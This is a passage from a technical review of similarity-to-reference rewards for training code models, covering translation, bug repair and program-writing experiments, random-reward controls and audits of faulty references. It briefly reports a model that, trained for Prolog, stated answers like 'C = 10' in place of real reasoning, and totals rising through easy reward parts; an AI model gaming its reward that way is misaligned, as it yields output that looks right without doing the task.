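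With w = 0.5 the loss is −log σ(2βd − m), and the push on d in each step is proportional to σ(m − 2βd). At the start d is zero, so the push depends on m alone:

| Semantic lead of the program that compiles (m) | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative push towards it | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

A semantic score can strengthen or weaken the training push on a pair, but the push is never negative, so the score can't change which program is preferred. If the two array-minimum translations in Wu and colleagues' example formed a pair in CTO, the incorrect one would be preferred, because it compiles and the `min_element` version does not. A good semantic score would only weaken the push toward the incorrect program.

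CTO also never compares two programs that both compile, although most logical errors occur in programs that compile. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*, hand-labelled 570 failed translations of single functions. They classed 49% as static semantic errors, such as a wrong function signature, and 27% as logical errors. A Java or C++ compiler catches many static semantic errors but almost no logical errors.

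### Swapping the score

Wu and colleagues trained CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with CTO, then repeated the training with CodeBLEU or CodeBERTScore as the semantic score. In a separate ablation they removed the semantic score, which leaves ordinary DPO on compiler pairs. They tested the models on TransCoder-Test (the functions from Lachaux and colleagues' set that have tests) and HumanEval-X (164 problems in several languages). The table averages their computational accuracy results over the six directions.

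| | CodeLlama, TransCoder-Test | CodeLlama, HumanEval-X | Qwen, TransCoder-Test | Qwen, HumanEval-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 79.6 | 66.6 | 86.8 | 75.7 |
| Compiler pairs, no semantic score | 81.1 | 68.3 | 88.4 | 76.4 |
| Compiler pairs and CodeBLEU | 80.9 | 68.6 | 88.4 | 76.8 |
| Compiler pairs and CodeBERTScore | 80.8 | 68.6 | 88.6 | 77.0 |
| Compiler pairs and source-anchored score | 82.8 | 69.6 | 89.7 | 77.7 |

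The reference-based scores add almost nothing to compiler feedback on these averages. The largest gain among the eight comparisons is 0.6 points, and the mean gain is under 0.2. The source-anchored score adds between 1.3 and 1.7 points.

One large drop pulls down the averages for both reference-based scores. With CodeLlama on TransCoder-Test, Python-to-Java translation fell to 73.9% with CodeBLEU and 73.4% with CodeBERTScore, compared with 77.4% for plain fine-tuning. Over the other five directions, both reference-based scores averaged 82.3%, compared with 81.5% with no semantic score and 83.5% with the source-anchored one. Across both models and both benchmarks, CodeBLEU did better than compiler pairs alone in 15 of 24 cases and worse in six, with a median gain of about half a point. These results suggest that reference-based scores are slightly useful, despite one bad failure.

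That failure may have more to do with formatting than with meaning. Wu and colleagues also tried IPO and SimPO, two other algorithms for training on preferences. On HumanEval-X, these cut CodeLlama's accuracy from 82.9% to about 41% for C++ to Java and from 56.7% to about 25% for Python to Java, but barely changed it for Java to Python. Qwen2.5-Coder showed the same pattern. Since only translations into Java got much worse, the models more likely picked up a formatting habit that the Java test program rejects than lost the ability to interpret the source code.

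Another part of the ablation, which Wu and colleagues call training "without syntax", is close to pure reference-anchored training. It doesn't use the source-anchored score. It runs DPO with the reference translation as the preferred program and the model's own non-matching outputs as the rejected ones, with help from the dataset's single example test. Compared with fine-tuning only, it gained 1.3 points for CodeLlama and 0.5 for Qwen on TransCoder-Test, and lost 0.3 and 0.2 on HumanEval-X.

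One reason for such small effects is that the models had already been fine-tuned to imitate the reference translations. This fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Coder's average on TransCoder-Test from 59.8% to 86.8%. A score that compares outputs with the same references provides little new information for further training.

### How firm the differences are

Wu and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs. TransCoder-Test has 464 to 482 tasks per direction, so a single result near 82% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. On HumanEval-X, a result near 60% has a standard error of about 3.8 points.

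Averages over six directions are steadier, as are comparisons of two models on the same tasks. On TransCoder-Test, training on the source-anchored score gave CodeLlama 54 more correct translations out of 2,826 than training on CodeBLEU, half of them from Python to Java, and gave Qwen 37 more. On HumanEval-X the gains were 10 and 9 out of 984. If two models disagree on one translation in ten, chance alone would produce gaps of around 17 on TransCoder-Test and 10 on HumanEval-X. The choice of tasks therefore probably doesn't fully explain the TransCoder-Test gaps, but it could easily explain those on HumanEval-X. This estimate understates the effect of chance, because the six directions reuse the same problems and a second training run with different random numbers might shift every figure.

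The best evidence for the source-anchored score is how consistently it beat CodeBLEU, with wins in 20 of the 24 comparisons, ties in two and losses in two.

TransCoder-Test also has the overlap problem that Shojaee and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues trained on XLCoST, and the task counts they list are those of the full test set, which includes the shared functions. They state that the semantic model had not seen the benchmarks, but they do not mention any filtering. Fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score by 27 points on TransCoder-Test and only 4 on HumanEval-X, as one would expect if TransCoder-Test shares its style and some of its problems with the training data. Every row of the table benefits from this, so it does not necessarily favour one score over another. Still, HumanEval-X is the cleaner test, and the advantage over the better reference-based score is smaller there, at 1.0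 and 0.7 points.

### Source or training?

Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage to scoring against the source, which avoids the semantic bottleneck. Even if the advantage is real, their experiment can't show that this is the cause, because the swap changed several things at once.

The source-anchored network was trained specifically on XLCoST programs with planted bugs. CodeBLEU is not trained, and Wu and colleagues describe no further training for CodeBERTScore, which also uses a smaller and older network, CodeBERT. Any of these differences could explain a point or two. The training is a serious candidate, since training on similar hard pairs greatly reduced CodeScore's error in Dristi and Dwyer's experiment.

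The missing control is a network with the same design and planted bugs that compares each candidate with the target-language reference. If it performed as well as the source-anchored score, the gain would come from better scoring, and if it performed worse, the bottleneck would be a plausible cause.

The source-anchored score also depends on the references, because its only examples of a good match are source programs paired with their references. Where XLCoST's C++ translations routinely use `int` for Python integers, the network learns to treat `int` as a faithful translation. Like a policy, it can average out scattered mistakes in the references, but it will learn the mistakes that recur across them.

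The scale of the scores also matters. Wu and colleagues stretch the cosines for the source-anchored score and standardise them within each group of candidates, so differences of 1 or 2 are common. They don't say whether they did the same for CodeBLEU and CodeBERTScore. Each pair consists of the two most similar texts available, so their raw scores might differ by only 0.02. That difference would change the push from 0.500 to 0.505, which is practically the same as having no semantic score. Unscaled scores would therefore make the three middle rows of the table nearly equal, as they are.

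Wu and colleagues don't report how often their network, or either reference-based score, ranks a passing translation above a failing one, a direct check that would have helped. They evaluate the network by the mix of planted errors and by a two-dimensional map in which programs from different languages are interspersed. The map suggests that the choice of language doesn't affect where the network places a program. That property is necessary, but a network could have it and still place a correct program next to a buggy one.

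The experiment doesn't test the claims about variety and inherited mistakes. All the results are for a single translation per task, and Wu and colleagues didn't count faulty references in XLCoST or check whether the models reproduced those faults.

### The PPOCoder comparison

Another result from Wu and colleagues looks far worse for reference-anchored rewards. They report applying PPO, with Shojaee and colleagues' reward and settings, to their own fine-tuned CodeT5. Accuracy fell in all six translation directions on TransCoder-Test and in five of six on HumanEval-X. Python-to-C++ accuracy dropped from 65.95% to 38.97%. They conclude that the reward doesn't always help and may destabilise a fine-tuned model.

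Set beside the figures that Shojaee and colleagues published in 2023, the TransCoder-Test results look different.

| | CodeT5 before PPO (2023) | PPOCoder (2023) | CodeT5 fine-tuned (2026) | "PPOCoder" (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ to Java | 39.9 | 72.1 | 73.65 | 72.20 |
| C++ to Python | 36.8 | 57.1 | 70.91 | 57.11 |
| Java to C++ | 45.2 | 65.6 | 80.73 | 65.74 |
| Java to Python | 27.4 | 52.1 | 72.41 | 52.15 |
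| Python to C++ | 26.1 | 39.0 | 65.95 | 38.97 |
| Python to Java | 15.9 | 51.1 | 66.39 | 51.24 |

(Shojaee and colleagues print 37.4 for Java to Python before PPO, but the outcomes in that column then add up to 110%. A value of 27.4 fixes the sum and agrees with their overall average.)

The two PPOCoder columns agree to within 0.15 points in all six translation directions. A new training run from a starting model that was 40 points better on average would not reproduce the old results in all six. The 2026 column most likely reflects the original model or its published scores, despite the description. In that case, 65.95% and 38.97% are scores from two different models, and training on similarity didn't cause the drop.

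The table does show how weak the 2023 starting point was. CodeT5 with better fine-tuning and no reward averaged 71.7% on TransCoder-Test, well above PPOCoder's 56.3%. The overlap with XLCoST accounts for part of that difference, and model size may account for more. PPOCoder's 24-point gain may therefore have come largely from fixing faults that more thorough fine-tuning would also have removed.

The HumanEval-X results have no published counterpart, so they may be new measurements. PPOCoder averages 40.3% on this benchmark, compared with 43.1% for the fine-tuned CodeT5, a modest deficit of 27 translations out of 984. It is again unclear which model produced the lower score.

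Jana and colleagues' run is the only clear outside test of PPOCoder on translation, and it showed a small benefit. No independent team appears to have replicated CTO. Its code is public, but in May 2026 nju-websoft's *CTO* repository had a single commit and no releases. Fan and colleagues compared eleven systems in August 2026, but PPOCoder and CTO were not among them. They included only systems with public code, partly because reimplementations often perform worse than the original papers report.

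## Training experiments on bug repair and program writing

In code translation, similarity rewards added little once a model had learned to imitate the references. They have worked best in bug repair, where running tests takes a lot of resources and an untrained model rarely succeeds. The model receives a bug report and some source files and must write a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. The reference is the patch that a developer wrote and the project accepted.

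### Graded similarity against exact match

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general chat model from Meta, with GRPO for 1,600 steps, sampling 16 patches for each of 32 bug reports per step. A response in the wrong format received a reward of −1. Any other response received the `difflib` similarity ratio, from 0 to 1, between its patch and the developer's. They ran none of the roughly 820,000 patches sampled during training. The prompt contained the full text of the files the developer had changed, plus some that needed no change, so the model also had to find the bug.

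To measure repair by itself, Wei and colleagues gave each model the right files for the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and took one answer per issue.

| | Correct format | Issues repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| The same, majority vote over 20 samples | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Fine-tuned on worked solutions | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Trained on similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

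Much of the rise from 5.4% to 34.8% probably comes from learning the patch format. The original model produced a well-formed patch for only 61 issues, and 27 of those patches (44%) worked. After similarity training, 174 of 478 well-formed patches (36%) worked. The 61 issues were probably easier than average, so the lower percentage doesn't necessarily mean the model became worse at repair. However, a reward for format alone might have produced a good part of the gain.

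The fine-tuned model is a fairer comparison because it followed the format as well as the similarity-trained model did. It repaired 26 fewer issues. If the two models had different outcomes on a fifth of the issues, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about ten, so similarity training probably taught the model something about repair. But the models differed in training data as well as reward. The fine-tuned model learned from reasoning that Llama had written around accepted patches, mixed with other coding and chat data.

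Wei and colleagues also repeated the reward training with the same data and settings but an exact-match reward, which gives 1 to a patch identical to the developer's and 0 to any other well-formed patch. The two models followed the format about equally well, but the exact-match model repaired fewer issues than the 34.8% achieved with graded similarity. Its average reward was still about zero at the end of training because real patches vary too much for the model to reproduce them exactly, so exact match had rewarded little except format. This comparison is the best single piece of evidence that a model can learn to fix bugs from a reward for closeness to a reference.

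The training did not damage other skills either. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, the score rose from 76.2% to 79.9%, while the fine-tuned model's score fell to 73.2%. On CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a program will output, the score rose from 61.9% to 75.5%. The score on the MATH benchmark rose by ten points, but by only 2.8 points under lenient marking of the answer's format.

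### How much of the 41% came from running tests

The main result of 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified came from a longer procedure in which the model chose the files to edit, wrote 500 patches for each issue, and wrote its own tests to reproduce the bug. The procedure then ran tests to rank the patches and submitted the top-ranked one.

The score was 33.6% with 20 patches per issue, 40.0% with 160 and 41.0% with 500. Sampling more than 20 patches and choosing among them therefore added 7.4 points. Increasing the number of tests to 20 had a smaller effect, raising the score from 38.8% to 41.0%. Although the model was trained without running any code, reaching its best score required running a great deal of code. Wei and colleagues list the size of this sampling budget among their method's limitations.

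At the time, 41.0% was the best published result for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The benchmark no longer separates the best models well. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 first, at 97.0% on September 1, and the company no longer runs the test on new models. Those models work as agents that can search a project and run commands, so the difference from 41% reflects this way of working as well as the models themselves. The experiments on rewards all used much weaker models, and a reward that helps a model scoring 30% may not help one scoring 90%.

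### Text similarity, rated similarity and chance

*Nemotron-Cascade*, a report from NVIDIA, compares two rewards for bug repair, one based on how similar the generated patch is to the developer's in text and the other on how similar it is in meaning. To score meaning, the researchers asked Kimi-Dev-72B, a coding model, whether the two patches were similar in meaning, and used the probability it assigned to "yes" as the reward. A probability avoids most of the ties that whole-number ratings produce. Both rewards were −1 for a patch that a parser could not read and 0 for one that changed nothing, and training used no KL penalty with either.

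The researchers started with a 14-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned for bug repair. They also tried setting every reward below 0.5 to zero. In testing, they gave each model the files that needed fixing, then four files retrieved by a search step. Each average covers four attempts per issue.

| | Right files, average | Right files, pass@4 | Retrieved files, average | Retrieved files, pass@4 |
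|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 41.7% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| Text similarity | 42.6% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Text similarity, zero below 0.5 | 42.8% | 58.0% | 41.6% | 55.2% |
| Rated similarity | 43.0% | 58.6% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| Rated similarity, zero below 0.5 | 42.9% | 57.0% | 42.1% | 56.8% |

Chance could explain many of these gaps. An average of 43% with a pass@4 of 58% implies that the model solves many issues nearly every time and many others almost never. A simple statistical model fitted to those two figures gives a standard error of about 0.9 points for the difference between two averages and about 1.5 points for the difference between two pass@4 scores. These estimates cover only the randomness in sampling patches, and a second training run could differ by more.

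With the right files, the text similarity reward produced a gain of 0.9 points (one standard error), and the rated similarity reward produced a gain of 1.3 points (one and a half standard errors). The 0.4-point difference between them is too small to be meaningful. Other runs in the same report varied only the maximum prompt length in training, and their averages ranged from 42.8% to 44.1%, a spread as large as the gain from rated similarity.

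The gains with retrieved files, 2.4 and 3.5 points, are probably too large to be sampling luck, but they may come partly from the prompts. During fine-tuning, the model saw only files that needed changes, while the prompts in the reward stage also included irrelevant files, so the model got practice in ignoring them. The ablation has no run that used the same prompts with a different reward, such as format alone or tests.

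The researchers set low scores to zero because they considered text similarity below 0.5 an unreliable guide. All four text-similarity results rose with this cutoff, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, but none of these gains exceeds the sampling error. With rated similarity, three of the four results fell slightly when the cutoff was applied. The researchers used no cutoff for the final models.

After the full repair stage, the final 14-billion-parameter model's average with retrieved files rose from 39.6% to 43.1%, the same 3.5-point gain as in the ablation. An 8-billion-parameter model gained more, rising from 31.6% to 37.2%. Training with a reward that does not use tests can therefore produce a useful gain, though these results do not separate the effect of the reward from that of the extra practice.

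### Better syntax or better repairs

*Satori-SWE* (Zeng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared the string-matching reward used by Wei and colleagues with a learned reward model, a network trained to classify patches as correct or incorrect. The reward model scores a patch without comparing it with the developer's. The policy was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, fine-tuned to improve on earlier patches shown in its prompt. The results cover the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, with the right files provided and scores averaged over three trials.

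| | Issues repaired | Patches with valid syntax |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 137 | 427 |
| String matching | 141 | 478 |
| Learned reward model | 171 | 404 |
| Both rewards | 179 | 471 |

String matching produced 51 more patches with valid syntax but only four more repairs, so the share of valid patches that worked fell from 32% to 29%. With the learned reward model, syntax errors increased, but 42% of the valid patches worked. Zeng and colleagues conclude that string matching alone may be an unreliable reward for software engineering.

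The two papers differ too much in models and training data for Satori-SWE to refute the earlier result. One possible reason for the different results is that the models started at different levels. Before reward training, 85% of Zeng and colleagues' patches already had valid syntax, while Wei and colleagues' model followed the required format 12% of the time. A reward that mainly teaches a model to write well-formed patches can therefore improve Zeng and colleagues' model much less.

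PPOCoder, the translation experiment in the previous section, showed a similar pattern. Its starting model often failed to write valid code, and the similarity terms greatly increased the share of programs that compiled. In Satori-SWE, adding string matching to the learned reward led to eight more repaired issues and more than offset the syntax errors that the learned reward had introduced. Similarity was useful there because it supplemented a reward that already distinguished good repairs from bad ones.

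### Writing short programs

Ouyang and colleagues compared rewards for training diffusion language models to write Python programs from descriptions. These models start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps. The researchers trained two of them, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, with a GRPO-style method, using ten samples per problem and a KL penalty of β = 0.01.

Their "semantic reward" is the share of tests that a program passes, so despite its name it is based on execution and involves no embeddings. Their similarity reward combines the token and syntax-tree cosines described earlier. The other rewards check whether the response contains any code (format), whether that code parses (syntax), and how it scores on Pylint, a tool that looks for mistakes and poor style without running the program (static checking).

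The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval and on LiveCodeBench, a harder collection of programming-contest problems.

| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Format | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Static checking | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
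| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |

Training DiffuCoder with a reward for similarity to a reference gave a HumanEval score almost 12 points higher than training it with a reward for passing tests. But rewarding only the presence of code gave 65.2, nearly as high as the similarity reward, so very little of that lead can come from the reference.

It is unclear whether similarity training improved the model. The format reward quickly approaches its maximum, which leaves GRPO almost nothing to learn from, so the format-trained model may be close to the starting model. If so, similarity training hardly changed DiffuCoder's performance, and training on tests made it worse. Scores from before reward training would show whether this is right, but Ouyang and colleagues' tables omit them for both models.

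On LiveCodeBench, the similarity reward did slightly worse than the format reward for both models. Dream-Coder did twice as well with similarity as with tests, but rewarding output just for containing code was enough to produce that gain. The evidence for using a reference is stronger on MBPP, the other collection of short Python problems. There, similarity beat format by 2.5 points for DiffuCoder, though it was slightly behind tests, and it was the best of the five rewards for Dream-Coder, at 62.5.

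Small gaps between results are unreliable for two reasons. First, every run used a single random seed, and some results are erratic. For example, rewarding DiffuCoder for format and tests together gave 48.0 on HumanEval, lower than with either reward alone. Second, the scoring is unclear. The paper describes a strict rule that counts a problem only if all three sampled programs pass, but 53.9% and 65.7% do not correspond to any whole number of HumanEval's 164 problems. Both scores are consistent with an average over three programs per problem.

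### Easy problems, hard problems and hints

The results in the table come from training on hard problems, which Ouyang and colleagues identified by how rarely an existing model solved them. They repeated the experiment with easier training sets. On the easy set, similarity gave DiffuCoder a HumanEval score of 63.2, its best from any single reward. On the medium set, combinations of rewards did best. They concluded that similarity suits easy problems and static checking suits hard ones.

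The ranking supports that conclusion, but the scores complicate it. Similarity gave a lower score after training on easy problems (63.2) than after training on hard ones (65.7). It ranked better on the easy set because its rivals did worse there. Static checking fell from 67.1 with hard problems to no more than 63.2 with easy ones.

Similarity could still plausibly be more informative on easy problems. When most attempts follow the same approach as the reference, the remaining differences may well be mistakes. On a hard problem, attempts can take a completely different approach from the reference, and the score is then little help in judging which attempt is closer to working.

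Ouyang and colleagues got better results by using the reference as a hint. During training, they revealed part of it while the model was generating a program, then rewarded the completed program for passing tests. With the first half revealed, DiffuCoder scored 68.9 on HumanEval, 61.7 on MBPP and 15.0 on LiveCodeBench, all higher than with the similarity reward. A hint makes it more likely that some attempts pass, so the test reward can differ between attempts, and a program loses no reward for departing from the reference after the hint. Revealing a random half of the tokens did not help and left the HumanEval score at 54.5.

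Hints need tests, but tests run quickly on problems this small. When Ouyang and colleagues replaced tests with static checking, they saved only 2.8 of the 29.3 seconds that each round of generation took. The time it takes to run code is a much better reason to use similarity for whole projects than for short functions.

### Adding similarity to a correctness reward

Satori-SWE's best result came from combining rewards, in line with Masud and colleagues' advice. Other combinations have worked less well. When Ouyang and colleagues added a similarity score to a reward for format, syntax and tests, Dream-Coder's HumanEval score rose from 67.1 to 70.9, but DiffuCoder's fell from 53.0 to 49.6. In their training curves, the total reward rose mainly through the parts that were easy to satisfy, while the share of tests passed hardly moved.

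Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) tested embeddings as part of a reward in *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to solve school mathematics problems by writing programs in Prolog, a language based on logical rules. One version of the reward covered the answer, syntax and format, and another added similarity to a reference program. The similarity score averaged the cosine similarity between the two programs' embeddings, taken from a general sentence model, and the share of the reference's predicate names that the generated program also used.

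They trained with four prompts and tested each model on 375 problems. The table gives results for a single attempt. Resemblance is their score, out of 100, for similarity to the reference program.

| Prompt | Accuracy without similarity | Accuracy with similarity | Resemblance without | Resemblance with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 77.9% | 80.3% | 3.2 | 17.6 |
| Fixed program layout | 85.3% | 73.6% | 5.6 | 29.1 |
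| Every number named as a fact | 34.4% | 33.1% | 31.2 | 33.3 |
| Model reviews its reasoning | 74.4% | 79.7% | 1.6 | 4.5 |

Average resemblance rose from 10.4 to 21.1, while average accuracy fell from 68.0% to 66.7%. With up to 20 attempts per problem, average accuracy was 82.7% under both rewards. Critics of similarity rewards predict this pattern, in which training increases resemblance without producing more correct answers. The effect varied by prompt, from 44 fewer problems solved to 20 more, and each figure comes from one training run. Mellgren and colleagues write that the reward without similarity consistently gave the highest accuracy, but their table has exceptions, including two of the four prompts here.

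The weights may have contributed to this result. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong number earned 1, while similarity added between 0.5 and 2. With everything else equal, a wrong program that closely matched the reference earned about 3 points, more than the 2.5 for a correct program written very differently. The reward in Shojaee and colleagues' work has the same fault.

Mellgren and colleagues wanted resemblance to the reference for its own sake because, without it, the model tended to work out the answer in English and then write a Prolog program that merely stated the result, such as `C = 10`. A reader can't check the reasoning in such a program. When the form of the code matters as well as its output, similarity to a well-written reference measures something that tests do not.

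### Random rewards as a control

A reward can raise a benchmark score even when it contains no information. Gupta and Joshi summarise a case in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025, and other model families improved little or got worse.

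*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which applies the same idea to code as well as arithmetic, describes tossing a coin to decide whether to reward each response, so that right and wrong answers have an equal chance of a reward. This result surprised people because the updates from these rewards should cancel out over many tosses.

One proposed explanation for the gains is that GRPO's limit on the size of each update affects outputs unevenly, so random rewards strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes such training as mainly changing the model's entropy, the spread of its output probabilities. Another explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama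 model. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a way to train software agents on test results plus a second reward, based on comparing pairs of attempts. Tests alone gave an average accuracy of 31.0% and a pass@3 of 45.0%. Adding the second reward raised these to 33.2% and 46.6%, while adding random numbers of the same size gave 30.9% and 42.8%. The researchers could therefore rule out extra variation alone as the cause of the gain.

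Experiments on similarity need the same kind of control, plus a run that rewards only format. The mathematics results make these controls especially important for Qwen models, which Zeng and colleagues, Mellgren and colleagues and the *Nemotron-Cascade* team all used as their starting point. A stricter control would score each program against the reference for a different task. The policy could still learn from this reward what accepted code generally looks like, but nothing about the task it was given. If training with the correct references worked better, the difference would measure what they contribute beyond that general style.

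### When similarity helps

Three of the repair experiments used text similarity as the reward and gave the model the right files at test time, so their gains can be compared. Wei and colleagues' model improved from 5.4% to 34.8%, Zeng and colleagues' from 27.4% to 28.1%, and the one in *Nemotron-Cascade* from 41.7% to 42.6%. The models and data differ, but the pattern fits the translation results. Similarity helps most when the policy can't yet write a valid answer in the required form, and any reward that checks the form can provide most of that benefit.

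After that stage, similarity is best used to give partial credit to failing attempts. Graded similarity's advantage over exact match supports this, because almost no patches received any reward under exact match. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* also supports this, although its second reward is not similarity to a reference. Ranking only the failed attempts raised average accuracy to 33.2%, while ranking only the successful ones raised it to 32.0% and slightly lowered pass@3. A similarity score applied only to failed attempts could not favour a success that resembles the reference over one that doesn't. It could still reward a near copy with a serious bug, so it works best on problems where the policy's approach is already close to the reference's.

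The practical case for training on similarity is strongest when there are no tests to run. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that the difficulty of managing containers had limited earlier execution-based training to about 10,000 distinct repair tasks. Wei and colleagues had millions of accepted patches. A weak signal from a very large archive may be more useful than a good one from a small set of tasks, but none of these experiments compares the two directly by spending the same budget on similarity over many tasks and on tests over a few.

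## Measurements of reference mistakes and output variety

The training experiments on translation and repair compared models mainly by how many of their programs worked. That comparison is not enough to test the critics' claims that a policy learns mistakes from its references and that its samples become more alike. Learned mistakes can do serious harm only if references are often wrong.

### Pairs that nobody has tested

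Most matched programs have no tests that could expose a mistake. *AVATAR* (Ahmad, Tushar and colleagues, 2021) contains Java and Python solutions to 9,515 problems from contest sites and other sources, but provides tests for only 250 examples. CodeNet, a collection of 13.9 million contest submissions in 55 languages, is easier to filter because the contest judges ruled on each program. *Multilingual Code Snippets Training for Program Translation* (Zhu, Suresh and Reddy, 2022) reports that the judges accepted only about half. A developer can drop the rejected programs, but two accepted solutions to a problem may still follow quite different logic.

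XLCoST, the dataset used for PPOCoder and CTO, and its predecessor CoST both come from GeeksforGeeks. Zhu and colleagues built CoST by matching the comments in different versions of a program. They found missing pieces, misaligned pieces and versions that did different things depending on the language. They fixed or discarded these by hand but don't report how many there were. Shojaee and colleagues removed XLCoST programs that do not compile, because the full data "could also contain flawed programs". However, a compiler catches few logical errors.

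None of these papers gives an error rate for its pairs. The best guide to XLCoST's error rate is the test set that Lachaux and colleagues built for their translator, TransCoder, because it comes from the same website and several teams have checked it by hand.

### Audits of the TransCoder test set

These functions should be easy to translate correctly. Davis (2020), in *The test set for the TransCoder system*, found that the Python versions average about 11 lines. Of the first 100 Java functions, 62 need only basic operations, common mathematical functions and recursion.

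*Explain-then-Translate* (2023) found faults in more than a quarter of the examples when checking C++-to-Python translation. Its evaluation covers 567 functions from the validation and test sets.

| Fault | Functions affected |
|---|---|
| Wrong Python reference | over 100 |
| Test demands exact equality between rounded numbers | over 40 |
| Test compares arbitrary "very large number" placeholders | about 12 |
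| Test uses inputs that make no sense for the task | 7 |
| Wrong or non-standard C++ source | about 5 |

At least 18% of the references were wrong. After the corrections, GPT-3.5's score rose from 80.8% to 90%, so about half of its apparent failures were caused by errors in the data.

*Exploring and Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a separate check of 568 functions by four programmers. They found 252 errors: 132 in Python, 58 in Java and 62 in C++. If no function had more than one error, the errors affected 28% of the tested Python functions and 12% to 13% of the tested Java and C++ functions. The counts include errors in test scripts as well as in programs. *ExeCoder* (2025) describes further repairs to the same data, including fixes for mismatched return types and for a stray comma that stopped a test from compiling.

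More than 60 of the wrong references make the same mistake of using `/` where Python needs `//`. Dividing two whole numbers in C++ drops the remainder, but `/` in Python keeps it. *Exploring and Unleashing the Power of Large Language Models* quotes the C++ formula `(b/m-1)*(b/m)/2`, which a language model mistranslated although the reference was right. With b = 7 and m = 2, the formula gives 3 in C++ but 4.375 when copied unchanged into Python. Of the 174 failed translations in the paper's sample, 20 had numerical precision errors like this one. Models and the people who write references can therefore make the same mistake, and a similarity reward would then reinforce it.

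According to the previous analysis of averaging, a similarity reward reinforces a mistake when more than half of the relevant references contain it. By a rough estimate, the division mistake is close to that threshold. Davis counted 243 division signs in 868 Java programs. At the same rate, 567 programs would contain about 159, so at most 159 of them use division. Sixty faulty references would be at least 38% of those. The share is higher if some programs divide more than once.

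An execution-based reward can have the same reference errors as a similarity reward. TransCoder's tests, for example, take their expected outputs from the reference, so a correct translation fails when the reference is wrong. To avoid this, the expected outputs have to come from the source program.

### A faulty reference, scored

HumanEval's references were wrong less often than TransCoder's. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduces EvalPlus, a tool that generates extra tests. Its developers rewrote all 164 reference solutions and found 18 defects by comparing the old versions with the new ones: ten logic errors, five mishandled edge cases, such as empty lists, and three solutions that were too slow.

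One of the ten is in problem 124, which asks for a function that checks dates. The reference has one check for months with 31 days and another, built the same way, for months with 30. Each is an `if` statement that returns `False` when its condition is true. This is the condition for the shorter months:

```python
month in [4,6,9,11] and day < 1 or day > 30
```

Python applies `and` before `or`, so this condition rejects the 31st of every month, including 31 December. Brackets around the two tests on `day` in each condition would fix this. The table compares three versions of the two checks with the reference, counting every symbol as a token.

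| Version | 31 December | 31 April | `difflib` ratio | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | rejects (wrong) | rejects | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Copy with `30` changed to `31` | accepts | accepts (wrong) | 0.981 | 0.950 |
| Brackets added | accepts | rejects | 0.963 | 0.810 |

The correct version scores lowest on both measures, below a program with a different mistake. In a GRPO group of two exact copies and two corrected versions, the copies would get an advantage of +1 and the corrected versions −1. With the `difflib` ratio as the reward and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would raise the odds of the copy over the corrected version by a factor of about 1.4.

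None of HumanEval's original tests exposes this mistake, so a reward based on them would give the copy and the corrected version the same score. This is less harmful than scoring the copy higher.

HumanEval is a benchmark and has had far more attention than any training collection is likely to get, which has helped reduce mistakes in its references. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), only two of 542 references from the extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP failed their own tests.

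### Merged patches as references

In bug repair, the accepted patch that serves as the reference can contain more than the fix. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020), in *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, had four people label every changed line in the fixes for 2,328 bugs from 28 Java projects. They estimate that only 17% to 32% of all changes corrected the bug. Most of the others altered tests, documentation and the like. When they counted only changes to production code, 66% to 87% corrected the bug.

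Unrelated lines in the reference limit how high a clean fix can score. If the model reproduces exactly the lines that matter and nothing else, its `difflib` ratio is 2 × 0.66 / 1.66 = 0.80 when those lines are 66% of the reference, and 0.29 when they are 17%. This harms training less than one might expect from these scores, because the model can rarely guess the unrelated lines. They therefore lower every attempt's score by a similar amount, and GRPO uses only the differences within the group.

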